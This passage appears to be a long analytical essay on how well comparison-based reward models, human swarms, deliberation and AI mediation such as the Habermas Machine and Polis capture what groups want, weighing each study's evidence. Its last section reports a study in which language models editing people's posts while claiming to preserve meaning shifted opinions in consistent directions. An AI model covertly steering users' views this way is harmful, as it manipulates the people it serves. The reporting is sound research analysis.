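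Comparisons alone can't reliably fix this, because they don't show how much people care. An even split between two answers could mean that all the raters are indifferent, or that two equal groups hold strong and opposite views. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only pooled comparisons can always rank answers by their average value to people. They also show that ordinary training does produce the right ranking when differences between raters affect every answer independently and in the same random way, since independent noise has little effect on the result, as in the jury theorem.

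A little more information from each rater would help. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons from each person instead of one are enough to identify what kinds of people are in the group and how common each kind is. How long people take to choose may also indicate how much they care. This fits the kidney studies, in which people were slower when they departed from their usual answer. Inconsistency can also be informative, since someone who chooses the bench on six days out of ten probably wouldn't much mind getting the ramp instead.

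The choice of answers to compare also affects the result. A developer usually gets these answers from a language model, which may produce many versions of the same answer. If the villagers compared nine almost identical statues instead of one, the ramp's Borda count would rise from 70% to 94%, while the bench's would stay at 60%. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that are very similar to others, but somebody has to decide what counts as very similar.

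Real reward models can do worse than a Borda count. They have to score answers that weren't in their training data, so they rely on features that many answers share. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can lead a simple reward model to score one answer above another that every rater prefers. Raters also have the same incentive as the villagers to misreport their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the raters are contractors who don't represent the public, the model learns a combination of their preferences, not society's.

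Developers can choose a different rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training methods that correspond to several classical voting rules. Each has advantages and drawbacks, but at least the developer has to decide which rule to use.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a way of answering that people would prefer at least half the time to any alternative, instead of scoring answers on a single scale. The result may be a random mixture of answers. For the three siblings, the mixture would give each kind of care a one-third chance. If one answer beats all the others, the method chooses it. Under Halpern and colleagues' assumptions, the method loses less of the possible benefit to people in the worst cases than ordinary training does, and no method that uses the same comparisons can do much better.

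A random mixture makes sense for a chatbot that answers a contested question thousands of times, because different users will see different views. It is less suitable for a decision that people make only once. The siblings could draw lots, but they might prefer to talk again and find out why Ben is so opposed to the care home.

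## How well human swarms express what a group wants

Ben can rank the care home last, but his ranking doesn't show whether he would mildly regret it or never forgive his sisters. A human swarm is supposed to capture this difference, because its members can pull the puck harder or hold out longer for something they care about. Rosenberg's company, Unanimous AI, has run several experiments, some with university researchers, to test whether swarms do this better than votes.

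### The fruit experiment

It is hard to test whether a procedure finds what a group wants, because nobody has a trusted record of the group's preferences to check the result against. Rosenberg and Willcox avoided this problem by using payments to give people known preferences. They divided 170 people into seven groups and split each group into two sides. Each group had to choose one of three fruits, and each fruit paid the two sides different amounts, from nothing to 25 cents a person. Participants could see their own payouts but not the other side's. Because the researchers set the payouts, they could work out which fruit would earn the group the most money in total. They wrote 100 questions like this, each with one best answer and a conflict between the two sides.

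Suppose there are ten people on each side, with the payouts in the researchers' own example.

| | Apple | Orange | Grape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member of side A gets | $0.20 | $0.05 | $0.00 |
| Each member of side B gets | $0.05 | $0.15 | $0.10 |
| Whole group gets | $2.50 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| First-choice votes | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Borda points | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Pairwise wins minus losses | 0 | 1 | −1 |

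Apple earns the group the most, but none of the three voting methods picks it. Plurality voting ends in a tie. The Borda count picks orange because nobody ranks it last. In pairwise votes, apple ties with both of the others and orange beats grape by 20 to 0, so orange wins.

Counting the rankings more cleverly wouldn't help. If orange paid side B 25 cents instead of 15, everyone would rank the fruits as before, but orange would earn the group $3.00 and be the best choice. A rule that uses only rankings treats both cases the same way, so it can't reliably get both right. It would also need the size of each side's gain or loss. In the original case, side A would lose 15 cents a person by switching from apple to orange, while side B would gain only 10.

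The swarms found the best fruit 82% of the time, well ahead of all three voting methods.

| Method | Chose the best fruit | Chose another | Tied | Success rate after sharing out ties | Average shortfall from the highest payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 35% | 10% | 55% | 62.5% | 11.5% |
| Pairwise | 49% | 27% | 24% | 60.3% | 10.3% |
| Borda | 52% | 33% | 15% | 58.3% | 10.6% |
| Swarm | 82% | | | 82% | 4.7% |

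If swarms were no better than votes, a gap this large would be very unlikely (p = 4.4 × 10⁻⁶). The swarms did better because they made fewer mistakes. A wrong choice cost a group roughly a quarter of the available money on average, whether it came from a swarm, a Borda count or pairwise voting.

This is the best evidence that swarms can pick up how strongly people feel. Someone on side B who sees the puck drifting towards apple has less to lose by giving way than someone on side A who sees it drifting towards orange. If people give way more readily when less is at stake, the puck will tend to reach the right place, even though nobody knows what the other side is being paid.

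### Problems with the comparison

Rosenberg and Willcox calculated what each voting method would choose if everyone voted according to their payouts, rather than holding actual votes. That is a reasonable guess at how people would vote on questions this simple, and it keeps careless mistakes from hurting the voting methods' results. But it gives voters no chance to respond to each other. The swarm's members could see the group getting stuck and change their minds, and voters could do the same if they saw a provisional result and then voted again. A comparison with repeated voting would show how much of the swarm's advantage comes from the puck and how much from letting people react to each other.

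Ties also affect the result a lot. Plurality voting tied on 55 of the 100 questions, and the researchers assumed that a coin toss would then find the best fruit half the time. (Counting half of all ties as correct gives exactly their figure for plurality, but 61% and 59.5% for the other two methods, slightly more than they report, which three-way ties might explain.) Plurality was right on 35 of the 45 questions it did settle, or 78%, though these may have been easier questions. A real committee that tied would probably vote again or discuss the question before tossing a coin.

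The scores also depend on the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately created conflicts, and rankings lose the most information when two sides want different things with different intensity. Voting would do better on questions that everyone cares about equally. The 60% score shows how well these methods did on a particular set of hard cases, and isn't an estimate of how often an ordinary vote goes wrong.

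The experiment's most important omission is a vote that uses scores. If everyone gave each fruit a point for every cent it would pay them, apple would get 250 points, orange 200 and grape 100. If people scored honestly, adding up the scores would find the best fruit on all 100 questions, compared with 82% for the swarm, and would require only a spreadsheet. The experiment shows that a method that responds to how strongly people prefer each option can beat methods that don't, but not that groups need a swarm to get this benefit.

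Defenders of swarms can answer that people wouldn't be honest about how much each option is worth to them. Side B could claim that orange was worth 25 cents and apple nothing, and orange would then win by 300 points to 200. But swarms have the same weakness. Anyone can hold their magnet tight against the puck and refuse to move, even if they care little, and software that infers conviction from behaviour could mistake stubbornness for strong feeling. The swarms did well even though participants kept the money and so had a reason to exaggerate, which counts in the swarms' favour. However, participants were playing for at most 25 cents a question and couldn't see what the other side stood to gain. Managers who used the system every month to divide a budget would have far more to gain from exaggerating and much more time to get good at it.

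The deadline could also favour people who lose nothing from a deadlock. If a swarm failed to agree within 60 seconds it got one more try, and if it failed again nobody was paid. Suppose apple pays each person on side A 20 cents and each person on side B nothing, while orange pays them 5 cents and 10 cents respectively. With ten people on each side, apple earns the group $2.00 and orange only $1.50. But side B loses nothing by holding out for orange, and side A may eventually give in because 5 cents is better than nothing. The same thing could happen if a landlord and his tenants used a swarm to decide what to do about a broken boiler. A deadlock might suit the landlord, even though it would leave the tenants without heat.

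The highest total payoff is only one standard for a good group decision. A fruit that pays one side 25 cents and the other side nothing earns more in total than a fruit that pays everyone 10 cents. A swarm that chose the second fruit would be wrong by the experiment's standard, although many people would think it the fairer choice. Using money also makes it easy to compare what different people want, because every payoff is in cents. There is no such unit for comparing one villager's attachment to the church with another's wish for a playground.

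### Divided British voters

A later experiment tested swarms on real political opinions. For *Prioritizing Policy Objectives in Polarized Groups using Artificial Swarm Intelligence* (2021), Willcox, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 237 Labour and Conservative voters, most of whom had a settled view for or against Brexit. The British innovation foundation Nesta funded the study.

The researchers wanted questions that would divide people, so they tried six on a pilot group and kept the three on which Labour and Conservative voters disagreed most. Each question asked people to rank six items. The questions covered government objectives, such as reducing crime and addressing climate change; political issues, including Brexit and fake news; and immigration policy.

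Sixty-seven of the participants worked in four groups of 8 to 20. They first ranked the items privately in a survey, then ranked them again as a swarm by repeatedly steering the puck to the least important item and removing it. The researchers turned the survey answers into two more lists, one by a Borda count and one by what they called majority voting, which ordered items by how many people had put them first. Participants then ranked the three unlabelled lists from most satisfying (1) to least satisfying (3). Another 170 people who had not helped make the lists also ranked them.

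| Who judged the lists | Swarm | Borda | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, on government objectives | 1.92 | 2.02 | 2.06 |
| Participants, on political issues | 1.73 | 1.82 | 2.24 |
| Participants, on immigration | 2.02 | 1.88 | 2.11 |
| Outsiders, on lists from group 1 | 1.77 | 1.85 | 1.87 |
| Outsiders, on lists from group 2 | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.15 |
| Outsiders, on lists from group 3 | 2.07 | 1.89 | 2.04 |
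| Outsiders, on lists from group 4 | 1.87 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

People were generally more satisfied with the swarm's lists than with the majority lists, but the swarm did no better than the Borda count overall. Outsiders clearly preferred Borda's lists from two of the four groups and the swarm's from one. Across all four groups, they slightly preferred Borda's lists, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.233).

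Nesta's *Combining Crowds and Machines* summed up the finding as "Want happier voters? Let them swarm!" The finding equally supports using a Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda devised in the 18th century and which can be done by hand. The report does say that the two methods were about equally satisfying, but its chart swaps their scores among participants on immigration, which makes the swarm look better than it was.

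Beating the majority lists was not much of an achievement, because the researchers ranked the objectives only by first-choice votes and broke ties at random. If all four Labour voters in the group of eight put climate change first and all four Conservatives put economic growth first, the other four objectives would have no first-choice votes. Their order would then be random, even if all eight people agreed that crime should come third. A method that uses people's full rankings ought to produce a more satisfying list.

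Outsiders are probably better judges of the methods than participants are. The lists had no labels, but someone who had just spent several minutes building one in a swarm might well recognise it, and might like it more for having helped to make it. The paper claims that the swarm was the only method outsiders liked better than participants did. In its figures, however, participants liked the swarm's lists slightly better, giving them an average score of 1.89, compared with about 1.93 from outsiders (lower is better). The difference is too small to matter, but the figures give no sign that swarms are especially good at pleasing people who were left out.

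Willcox and colleagues also re-ran the analysis, varying the share of Labour voters among the outsiders from 25% to 75%. The best method for each group's lists usually stayed the same. They describe this as weak evidence that swarm and Borda lists would still satisfy a public that differed from the people who made the lists.

### Changing answers under other people's eyes

People can answer quite differently in a swarm than in private. Willcox, Rosenberg and Domnauer, in *Analysis of Human Behaviors in Real-Time Swarms*, asked ten groups, 238 people in all, to rate from 1 to 5 how important it was to take various subjects at high school. As in the British study, everyone answered the 25 questions first in a survey and then as part of a swarm.

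In the first second of each swarm, people's pulls were much like their survey answers, which suggests that neither the magnets nor a second look at the question had changed their minds. By the end, their pulls had shifted an average of 0.7 points towards rating subjects as more important. Even after the researchers corrected for this general rise, the swarm's answers differed from the survey's on 11 of the 25 questions, compared with about one expected by chance.

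The time people spent pulling for each answer shows how this happened. They stayed with their first choice about 80% of the time, and 44% of them switched at least once, nearly always towards the group's middle answer. The researchers see this as compromise, in which people weigh their own view against the support they can see for other views. It could also be conformity, since the average question took less than 19 seconds and nobody could argue for drug education or algebra. People could learn only which way the others were pulling.

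A family choosing a film only needs an answer everyone can put up with, so it wouldn't matter whether people were persuaded or just gave way. But a developer who wants to know what people value needs to tell the two apart. One way would be to ask each person privately the next day. If they still gave the swarm's answer, they had probably changed their minds, but if they went back to their earlier one, the swarm had measured how far they would give way in a group.

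In an earlier study by Unanimous AI, most participants thought a swarm expressed their priorities better than a survey did. The 43 participants, all Americans, chose five priorities for the president and Congress taking office in 2017, first in a survey and then as a swarm. Universal healthcare and jobs came first and second both times. The survey's next three were eliminating poverty, defeating ISIS and reducing inequality, while the swarm's were repairing infrastructure, ensuring fair elections and cutting the cost of college. When participants compared the lists, 66% said the swarm's was closer to their own priorities and 74% said it better represented the group's.

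The company says people tend to give noble answers in surveys, while the give and take of a swarm brings out more realistic ones. Some participants did say that ending poverty wasn't a realistic goal. But this isn't obviously a reason to prefer the swarm's choices, which the company itself describes as having a more direct effect on the participants' own lives. Someone can sincerely believe that other people's poverty matters more than her daughter's college fees and still pull for lower fees when the puck starts moving that way. If we distinguish values from preferences, the survey may have come closer to her values. With only 43 people, the 66% figure also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

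### Feeling heard in a large conversation

Conversational swarms, in which AI agents carry points between small discussion groups, let people give reasons. In *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI*, Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues asked two groups of about 75 people to think of new uses for surplus traffic cones and toilet plungers. Each group did one task in a conversational swarm and the other in a single large chat room, with twelve minutes for each. Of the 147 people who answered a survey afterwards, 75% preferred the swarm, and more than 80% said it made them feel more heard.

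This is a good reason to use a swarm instead of a 75-person chat room, where messages probably go past faster than anyone can read them. But the researchers compared the swarm only with that chat room, so the result doesn't show whether people liked the AI links or just liked talking in groups of five. They also measured how the experience felt, and a woman could feel thoroughly heard because four friendly people agreed with her, even if her idea never reached the other fourteen groups.

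Another test came closer to measuring what a group wants. *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, by Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, describes a conversation in which 80 people discussed candidates for US political office. The group settled on one within six minutes, and the conversation produced more than 200 reasons for supporting that candidate. Finding out whether most of the 80 wanted that candidate would require comparing the result with a secret ballot of the same people. The two could differ because the software has to judge people's support from what they type. A person who writes three enthusiastic messages and a person who writes "fine by me" each have one vote in a ballot, but they may not count equally in a conversation.

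### Questions with a right answer

Researchers have also tested the accuracy of swarms. In one test, about 240 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph. According to Rosenberg, the conversational swarm was off by 12%, compared with 25% for the combined survey answers and 55% for the average person. The gap is large, but the test involved only one question.

The main experiment in *Towards Collective Superintelligence* used IQ test puzzles in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern. People working alone got 45.7% right. Groups of about 35, talking in linked subgroups of five, got 80.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues also simulated groups whose members voted without talking, and these got 64.1%. The benefit of talking was largest on hard puzzles, where one person who has spotted the pattern can explain it to the others. But the researchers didn't test separate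 groups of five without AI agents connecting them, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the swarm rather than ordinary conversation.

Unanimous AI's researchers also report successes with doctors and financial traders. Rosenberg writes that small groups of doctors made 33% fewer errors in reading chest X-rays when working as a swarm than with traditional methods. Rosenberg and Willcox say that swarms of traders forecast market indices 26% more accurately, but Rosenberg's later chapter says 36%. Both publications appear to describe the same study, since each cites a 2017 paper on traders' swarms from the same conference, and neither explains the difference.

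If all these results hold up, they show that swarms are good at combining what people know, which is a different ability from expressing what people want. Suppose nine of ten radiologists think an X-ray is clear, but the tenth has noticed a faint shadow and pulls hard for pneumonia until the others give way. If the patient has pneumonia, the swarm has worked very well. Now suppose nine of ten villagers mildly want a playground, and the tenth pulls hard for a war memorial until the others give way. The puck may have moved in the same way, but there is no fact like the patient's pneumonia to show that the tenth villager was right. He may have cared so much that the others were glad to let him have the memorial, or he may just have been more stubborn than they were.

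A swarm that is good at finding facts must be able to depart from what most of its members first thought. On questions of values, the same ability could make it represent its members less faithfully. Accuracy tests can't reveal this problem because they score only the final answer, not how the group reached it.

The fruit experiment's two authors both worked for the company, and company staff were also among the researchers on the British and IQ studies, alongside university co-authors. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the company has helped outsiders check them by publishing data from the high-school study and a fruit study. The most useful replication would come from a team with no stake in the software and would test a score vote and a repeated vote alongside the swarm.

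### Swarms without people

A swarm may not need people if its purpose is accuracy. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, tested "swarms" of language models on eight estimation problems, such as the cost of rebuilding the New York subway from scratch. They used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of which is now among the strongest models. They asked each model every question 30 times and averaged its answers, then averaged a mixture of answers from all three.

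Averaging reduced the error in nearly every case, but this is less impressive than it sounds. If x₁ to xₙ are the estimates and t is the true value, then:

|(x₁ + … + xₙ)/n − t| ≤ (|x₁ − t| + … + |xₙ − t|)/n

The left-hand side is the error of the average estimate, and the right-hand side is the average error of the separate estimates. So the average can never do worse than a typical estimate, whatever the quality of the crowd. How much averaging helps depends on whether the errors point in different directions. Suppose the true value is 100. Estimates of 80, 90 and 130 are wrong by 20 on average, but their average is exactly right. Estimates of 70, 80 and 90 are also wrong by 20 on average, but they are all too low, so their average is wrong by 20 as well.

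Averaging a single model's answers often didn't reduce the error. When Claude estimated the share price of an unnamed online retailer, averaging its 30 answers didn't help, which means that none of them was too high. Mixing the models sometimes helped more. On the subway question, GPT-5 and Gemini tended to guess too high and Claude too low, and combining them cut the average error from about 110% to 72%. The group still did worse than its best member, Claude, whose own averaged answers were off by only about 41%.

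Brenne and Meske averaged separate answers from models that never responded to one another, so these aren't swarms in Rosenberg's sense. They also didn't test preferences. But their approach is a problem for anyone who defends human swarms mainly by their results on gumballs and IQ puzzles, because asking a model the same question 30 times is far cheaper than gathering 240 people online. The villagers would still have a reason to help decide about the playground, since it is their money and their village, but that reason doesn't depend on how well they can count gumballs.

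## How well deliberation and AI mediation express what a group wants

In a swarm, the villagers can pull for a playground, but they can't explain why they want one. In deliberation, people exchange reasons before they decide. This might reveal more about what a group wants, but talking also changes what people want, which makes the result harder to interpret.

We can test a method for finding out what a group wants by asking whether a second group from the same village would reach the same answer, whether the answer reflects the views of everyone in the group, and whether people judge better after talking than before. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others. For example, a village meeting where the main landowner always gets his way produces repeatable results, but they reflect only his views.

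### What groups leave out

One reason for groups to deliberate is to share what each member knows. Psychologists use "hidden profile" experiments to test whether groups do this. In these experiments, the best choice becomes clear only if members pool their knowledge. Tisdall (2026), in *Consensus*, gives the example of a committee choosing between two job candidates, Joan, who has four strengths, and Mary, who has seven. Suppose the committee has three members, who all know Joan's four strengths but only one of Mary's. Each member also knows two more of Mary's strengths that the others don't. Every member therefore sees four strengths in Joan and three in Mary and prefers Joan, although together they know enough to prefer Mary.

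Groups usually fail to find the best option when the information needed to identify it is split among their members, a situation called a hidden profile. Tisdall reports that in Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies and 3,189 groups, groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. They talked far more about what everyone already knew than about what only one person knew. According to *Quality of group decisions by board members*, one reason groups miss the best option is that they tend to stick with whatever most members preferred beforehand.

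The experimenters design these problems so that the shared information is misleading. In an ordinary meeting, shared information will often point to the right choice, so the meta-analysis doesn't measure how often real committees choose badly. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the favoured option, made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict.

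The same habit can keep a group from learning what its members need. If only one villager knows that the school bus can't take her son's wheelchair, and the meeting spends an hour on the parking problem everyone complains about, the others may vote against a ramp they would have supported if they had known.

Discussion can also push people further in the direction they already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. Five villagers might each mildly favour banning cars from the high street for a different reason, while all knowing the same reason against it. After discussing it, each has heard five reasons for the ban and only one against, so they may all favour it more strongly. *The Dark Side of Morality* cites studies in which discussion made moderately prejudiced people more prejudiced and led juries to impose harsher punishments. The villagers who didn't want a family in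 the cottage might well have left a long, courteous discussion even more determined to refuse them.

*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) notes that deliberating groups sometimes move towards moderate opinions rather than extreme ones, and that researchers largely don't know why this happens in some cases and not in others. If the outcome depends on who takes part, one group's conclusion is a poor guide to what another would decide.

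### What short discussions can do

The most encouraging evidence comes from questions of fact. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 5,180 people at a public event. Participants first wrote down private estimates for eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute per question. Finally, they answered all eight again in private.

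The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. A second try doesn't explain this, because averages improved by less than 3% on the questions nobody had discussed. In a later laboratory experiment with 100 people, participants mostly said they had reached agreement by sharing arguments and reasoning together. People may not know exactly how they reached an answer, but the groups were more accurate than seven simple rules for combining their members' estimates, including taking the average and following the most confident person.

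Discussion can also help people agree on moral questions. In the 2019 study, groups of three discussed how acceptable various actions were. They often reached consensus when the members with extreme views weren't very sure of them and another member was confident in a moderate view. Navajas and colleagues call these confident members "confident grays" and think they act as mediators. They may help a group agree, but they could also give moderate opinions more influence than the number of people holding them justifies. The moderate view isn't always the best one. In 1780, for example, a moderate view on slavery was worse than the abolitionist view.

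Group discussion seems to change people's private views, not only what they say in front of others. In *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups is facilitated by interbrain synchrony*, participants rated moral dilemmas privately before and after a group discussion, and their ratings were closer together afterwards. Because the final ratings were private, they are stronger evidence of a real change than anything recorded from a swarm. The ratings don't show whether people had heard a good argument or had come to like the people they were talking to.

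Agreement may be harder to reach when people have more at stake. *Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments* describes a deliberation among people with different interests in how a public health system pays for costly new drugs. The organisers sent participants a sheet of moral arguments in advance and asked them to weigh the arguments together, but had difficulty getting them to find common ground.

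### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls to find out what the public would think if people had the time and information to consider a question properly. Organisers poll a random sample and give the participants balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts, and then answer the same poll again. The difference between the two polls measures how the whole event changed their opinions.

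The overall change in support doesn't show how many people changed their minds. If support for a policy rises from 60% to 75%, 15 people in every 100 may have become supporters, or 25 may have started supporting it while ten stopped. The news may also have changed opinions between the two polls, so the organisers need a comparison group that answers both polls without taking part in the event.

A second poll on the final afternoon of a deliberation can't show whether participants' new opinions will last. People may go home, talk to their families and return to their old opinions within a month, so the organisers have to poll them again later. This later poll is particularly important if a developer wants to use the results to set an AI system's values, because the system might follow those values for years after the participants have changed their minds again.

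*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* uses Fishkin's own "trilemma" to explain the limits of deliberative polls. A democratic process should include as many people as possible, give them an equal voice and let them think carefully, but it is hard to do all three at once. Deliberative polls do well on equality and careful thought, but they can't include many people. They also take a lot of time, so people who work nights or care for a relative are less likely to take part, and the resulting group may not be representative even if the invitations were random.

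### How Polis maps disagreement

Polis, the website that supplied the statements for Anthropic's public constitution, can include thousands of people because they mainly vote on short statements. Its software records their votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, using 1 for "agree", −1 for "disagree" and 0 for "pass". A statistical method then compresses the table into a map on which people who voted alike are close together, and a clustering algorithm divides the people into groups.

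Polis groups people by how they vote, so it doesn't need to interpret the statements. If most villagers who agree with "We need a playground" disagree with "The church roof comes first", and most who agree with the second disagree with the first, Polis will put the two sides in different groups. It can then look for statements that both groups support, such as "The council should publish its accounts".

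Some people vote on only a few statements, so Polis adjusts for small numbers of votes. It estimates a group's support for a statement as (number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2). If 45 of 50 voters in one group agree, the estimate is 46/52, or 0.88. If the only two voters in the other group both agree, the estimate is 3/4 instead of 1, so two votes can't make the group look unanimous. Multiplying the two estimates, as in the Anthropic trial, gives the statement a score of 0.66.

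*Habermolt* (2026) contrasts Polis, which maps disagreement within a group, with tools that produce a single consensus statement. The map is useful for representation because a village council can see that some residents want a playground, even if they lose. But the map depends on which statements people vote on. If half the statements are about parking, the software may divide the village into drivers and pedestrians. Starting with different statements could therefore sort the same people into different groups and change which statements count as bridging them.

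Vague statements are as much of a problem here as in the Anthropic trial. Both groups might support "The village should do more for young people" even if one wants a playground and the other a church youth club.

### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system designed to find common ground in what people write, not just in how they vote. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Groups usually had five people and spent about 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

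1. Each person privately writes an opinion of between 10 and 200 words.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements for the group as a whole.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates. The software combines the predicted rankings to choose which ones to show the group, and people then rank these themselves.
4. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
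5. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements and chooses among them in the same way. People rank these, then say whether they prefer the revised winner or the original one.

The voting rule in step 3 prevents nearly identical candidates from splitting the vote. The predicted rankings serve the same purpose as the virtual voters in DeepMind's money-sharing game, and real people again check the result.

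To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, with one member of each group acting as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. People preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging about 126 words compared with 105 for the mediators', but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

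This is a real but modest advantage over amateurs. A professional mediator might have beaten the AI. Neither side's statement in this comparison went through a round of critiques. According to the article's one-page summary, outside judges rated the AI's statements higher for perceived fairness, but the main text reports no statistically clear difference in the judges' ratings of whether the statements were a fair summary or included the minority's view. The judges did find the AI's statements clearer and more informative.

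The critiques seem to have helped. In the three main sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. To check whether people simply liked whatever they had just worked on, Tessler and colleagues ran another test with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques and then ranked new statements from two systems, only one of which was given the critiques. They preferred the statements from the system that was given them.

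Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average. The researchers estimated that minority views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, probably because people in the minority had more to complain about in the first version. This is reassuring, but the researchers measured only where a statement fell between "agree" and "disagree", so a statement could move towards the middle by becoming vaguer, without including the minority's reasons.

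### Whether the machine reduces division

Tessler and colleagues scored agreement within a group by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's. A group of five that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, and one that splits three to two scores 20. The average score rose by about eight points after people used the system. A three-to-two group gains 40 points when one person joins the majority, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one person changing sides in every fifth group. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

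Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and their groups didn't become less divided, so exposure to other views doesn't seem to be enough. But groups converged similarly in the rounds that human mediators won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator look for common ground, whether that mediator is a person or a machine.

Some critics doubt that reducing division is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas didn't think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. For example, the only person in a group who opposes a new road may have the best argument, but if she signs a statement she can accept, the council may never learn how strong her objection was. Tessler and colleagues reply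 that a group statement can describe disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair record without sharing every view in it.

People also never talk to each other in the Habermas Machine. This protects a shy person from a loud one, but the villagers wouldn't get to know their neighbours or build the trust they might need when the building work runs late and over budget. Some people may not want a machine involved at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 people in Germany, which found that they were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI facilitated it. If people who distrust AI stay away, even a perfectly fair mediator will leave out their views.

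### Giving separate groups the same question

The simplest test of reliability would be to give two independent panels the same question and compare their answers. Small panels would often disagree by chance. If 60% of the public support a policy, a random group of five has a 68% chance of containing a majority in favour, and two such groups will have majorities on the same side only 57% of the time. Two panels of 101 people would have majorities on the same side about 96% of the time.

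The closest thing to this test is a virtual citizens' assembly that Tessler and colleagues held in 2023. They recruited 200 people representative of the UK by age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. Over three weekly sessions, small groups used the Habermas Machine to discuss the same nine questions. On five of the questions, there was some evidence that opinions moved in the same direction across the groups.

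| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The changes on prison and asylum are statistically the strongest, and the other three are more marginal. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. Two of the changes turned a minority into a majority, so on those issues a government that followed the first poll would have done the opposite of one that followed the second.

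Separate groups moved in the same direction, which suggests that the process has a repeatable effect. But all the groups had the same software and organisers, so a bias in either could also explain the shift. The researchers found no clear evidence that groups were more likely to move towards a position when the AI's statements leaned that way (p = 0.15). The estimated effect was positive, though, and the test was too imprecise to rule out a small influence.

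The Eiffel Tower study is less encouraging, because discussion brought the members of each group closer together but moved the groups' averages further apart. This was useful for estimating heights, since averaging several groups cancelled out some of their errors. But it is a problem for a council that convenes only one panel, because the result may depend heavily on who was seated together. A stricter test would use separate official panels, each with its own organisers, experts and briefing materials. If they agreed, a council could be more confident that the public would reach the same conclusion.

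### What AI summaries leave out

When thousands of people write to a council, nobody can read everything, so officials may see only a summary. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI to write these summaries, but accepts that language models' summaries often under-represent minority views.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated how well AI summaries captured them. The researchers used these ratings to train a judge model. They also gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked people whether their view differed from most Americans'.

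People who said yes were less well represented in every model's summaries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. These gaps are small, but the best and worst models' overall scores differed by only 0.07. When the researchers used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen opinions showed almost no gap.

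The two ways of finding minorities picked out almost entirely different people. Some who felt alone in their views had written fairly ordinary things, such as that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. Others had said something unusual without realising it, like the person who used AI to help brew kombucha. A good summary of 1,000 opinions can leave out the kombucha, but it should include the only person who points out that a new form is impossible to fill in without sight. A low score could reflect either omission.

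The judge model's scores also correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48. The model might score vague or unusual opinions lower regardless of the summary, which would exaggerate the gap. The best check would be to show the summary to the people who wrote the opinions and ask whether it included what they meant. The Habermas Machine does something similar when it invites critiques, which may be why its revised statements gave minorities extra weight.

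### How small changes can steer a group

An AI system can include everyone's view and still change it slightly. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still tended to shift opinions in particular directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism. A model's stated opinion didn't reliably predict the shift. When asked about atheism, the models gave positive answers, but they made other people's posts about it more negative.

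The researchers then used a mathematical model to work out what happens when people keep reading one another's edited posts. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The AI turns an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the position it pulls towards and a smaller m means a stronger pull. People combine what they read with their original opinion, to which they give weight λ. If everyone starts with the same opinion x₀ and gives it the same weight, they will eventually settle at:

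x* = [λx₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν] / [1 − (1 − λ)m]

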